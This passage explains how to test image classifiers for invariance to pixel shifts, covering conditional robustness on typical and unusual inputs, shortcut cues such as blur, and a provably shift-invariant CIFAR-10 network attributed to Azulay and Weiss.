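Invariance measured on one test set does not carry over to pictures unlike those in the test. Azulay and Weiss's networks would have looked almost invariant to a one-pixel shift on typical photographs, but clearly not on unusual ones. A tester can look for this problem by reporting conditional robustness (CR) separately for typical and unusual inputs, or by including categories that the model never saw transformed in training. CR leaves out the inputs that the model originally got wrong, so the tester can also report consistency for those.

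A model may also keep its answers for the wrong reason. It may ignore its input, like the classifier that always answers "cat", or ignore changes that should alter its answer. Or it may have learned to use the transformation as a clue, as the face-recognition networks did with blur.

Showing that a model is invariant for all inputs requires a proof about how it works. Azulay and Weiss built one network with such a proof. It classified the small pictures in CIFAR-10 without skipping any responses, so their argument about sums applies in full. Its label didn't change when they shifted pictures of sizes that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to a matching network with strides. The method needs too much computation to be practical for large photographs. The proof also covers only shifts, so the network could still fail on a tilted picture.
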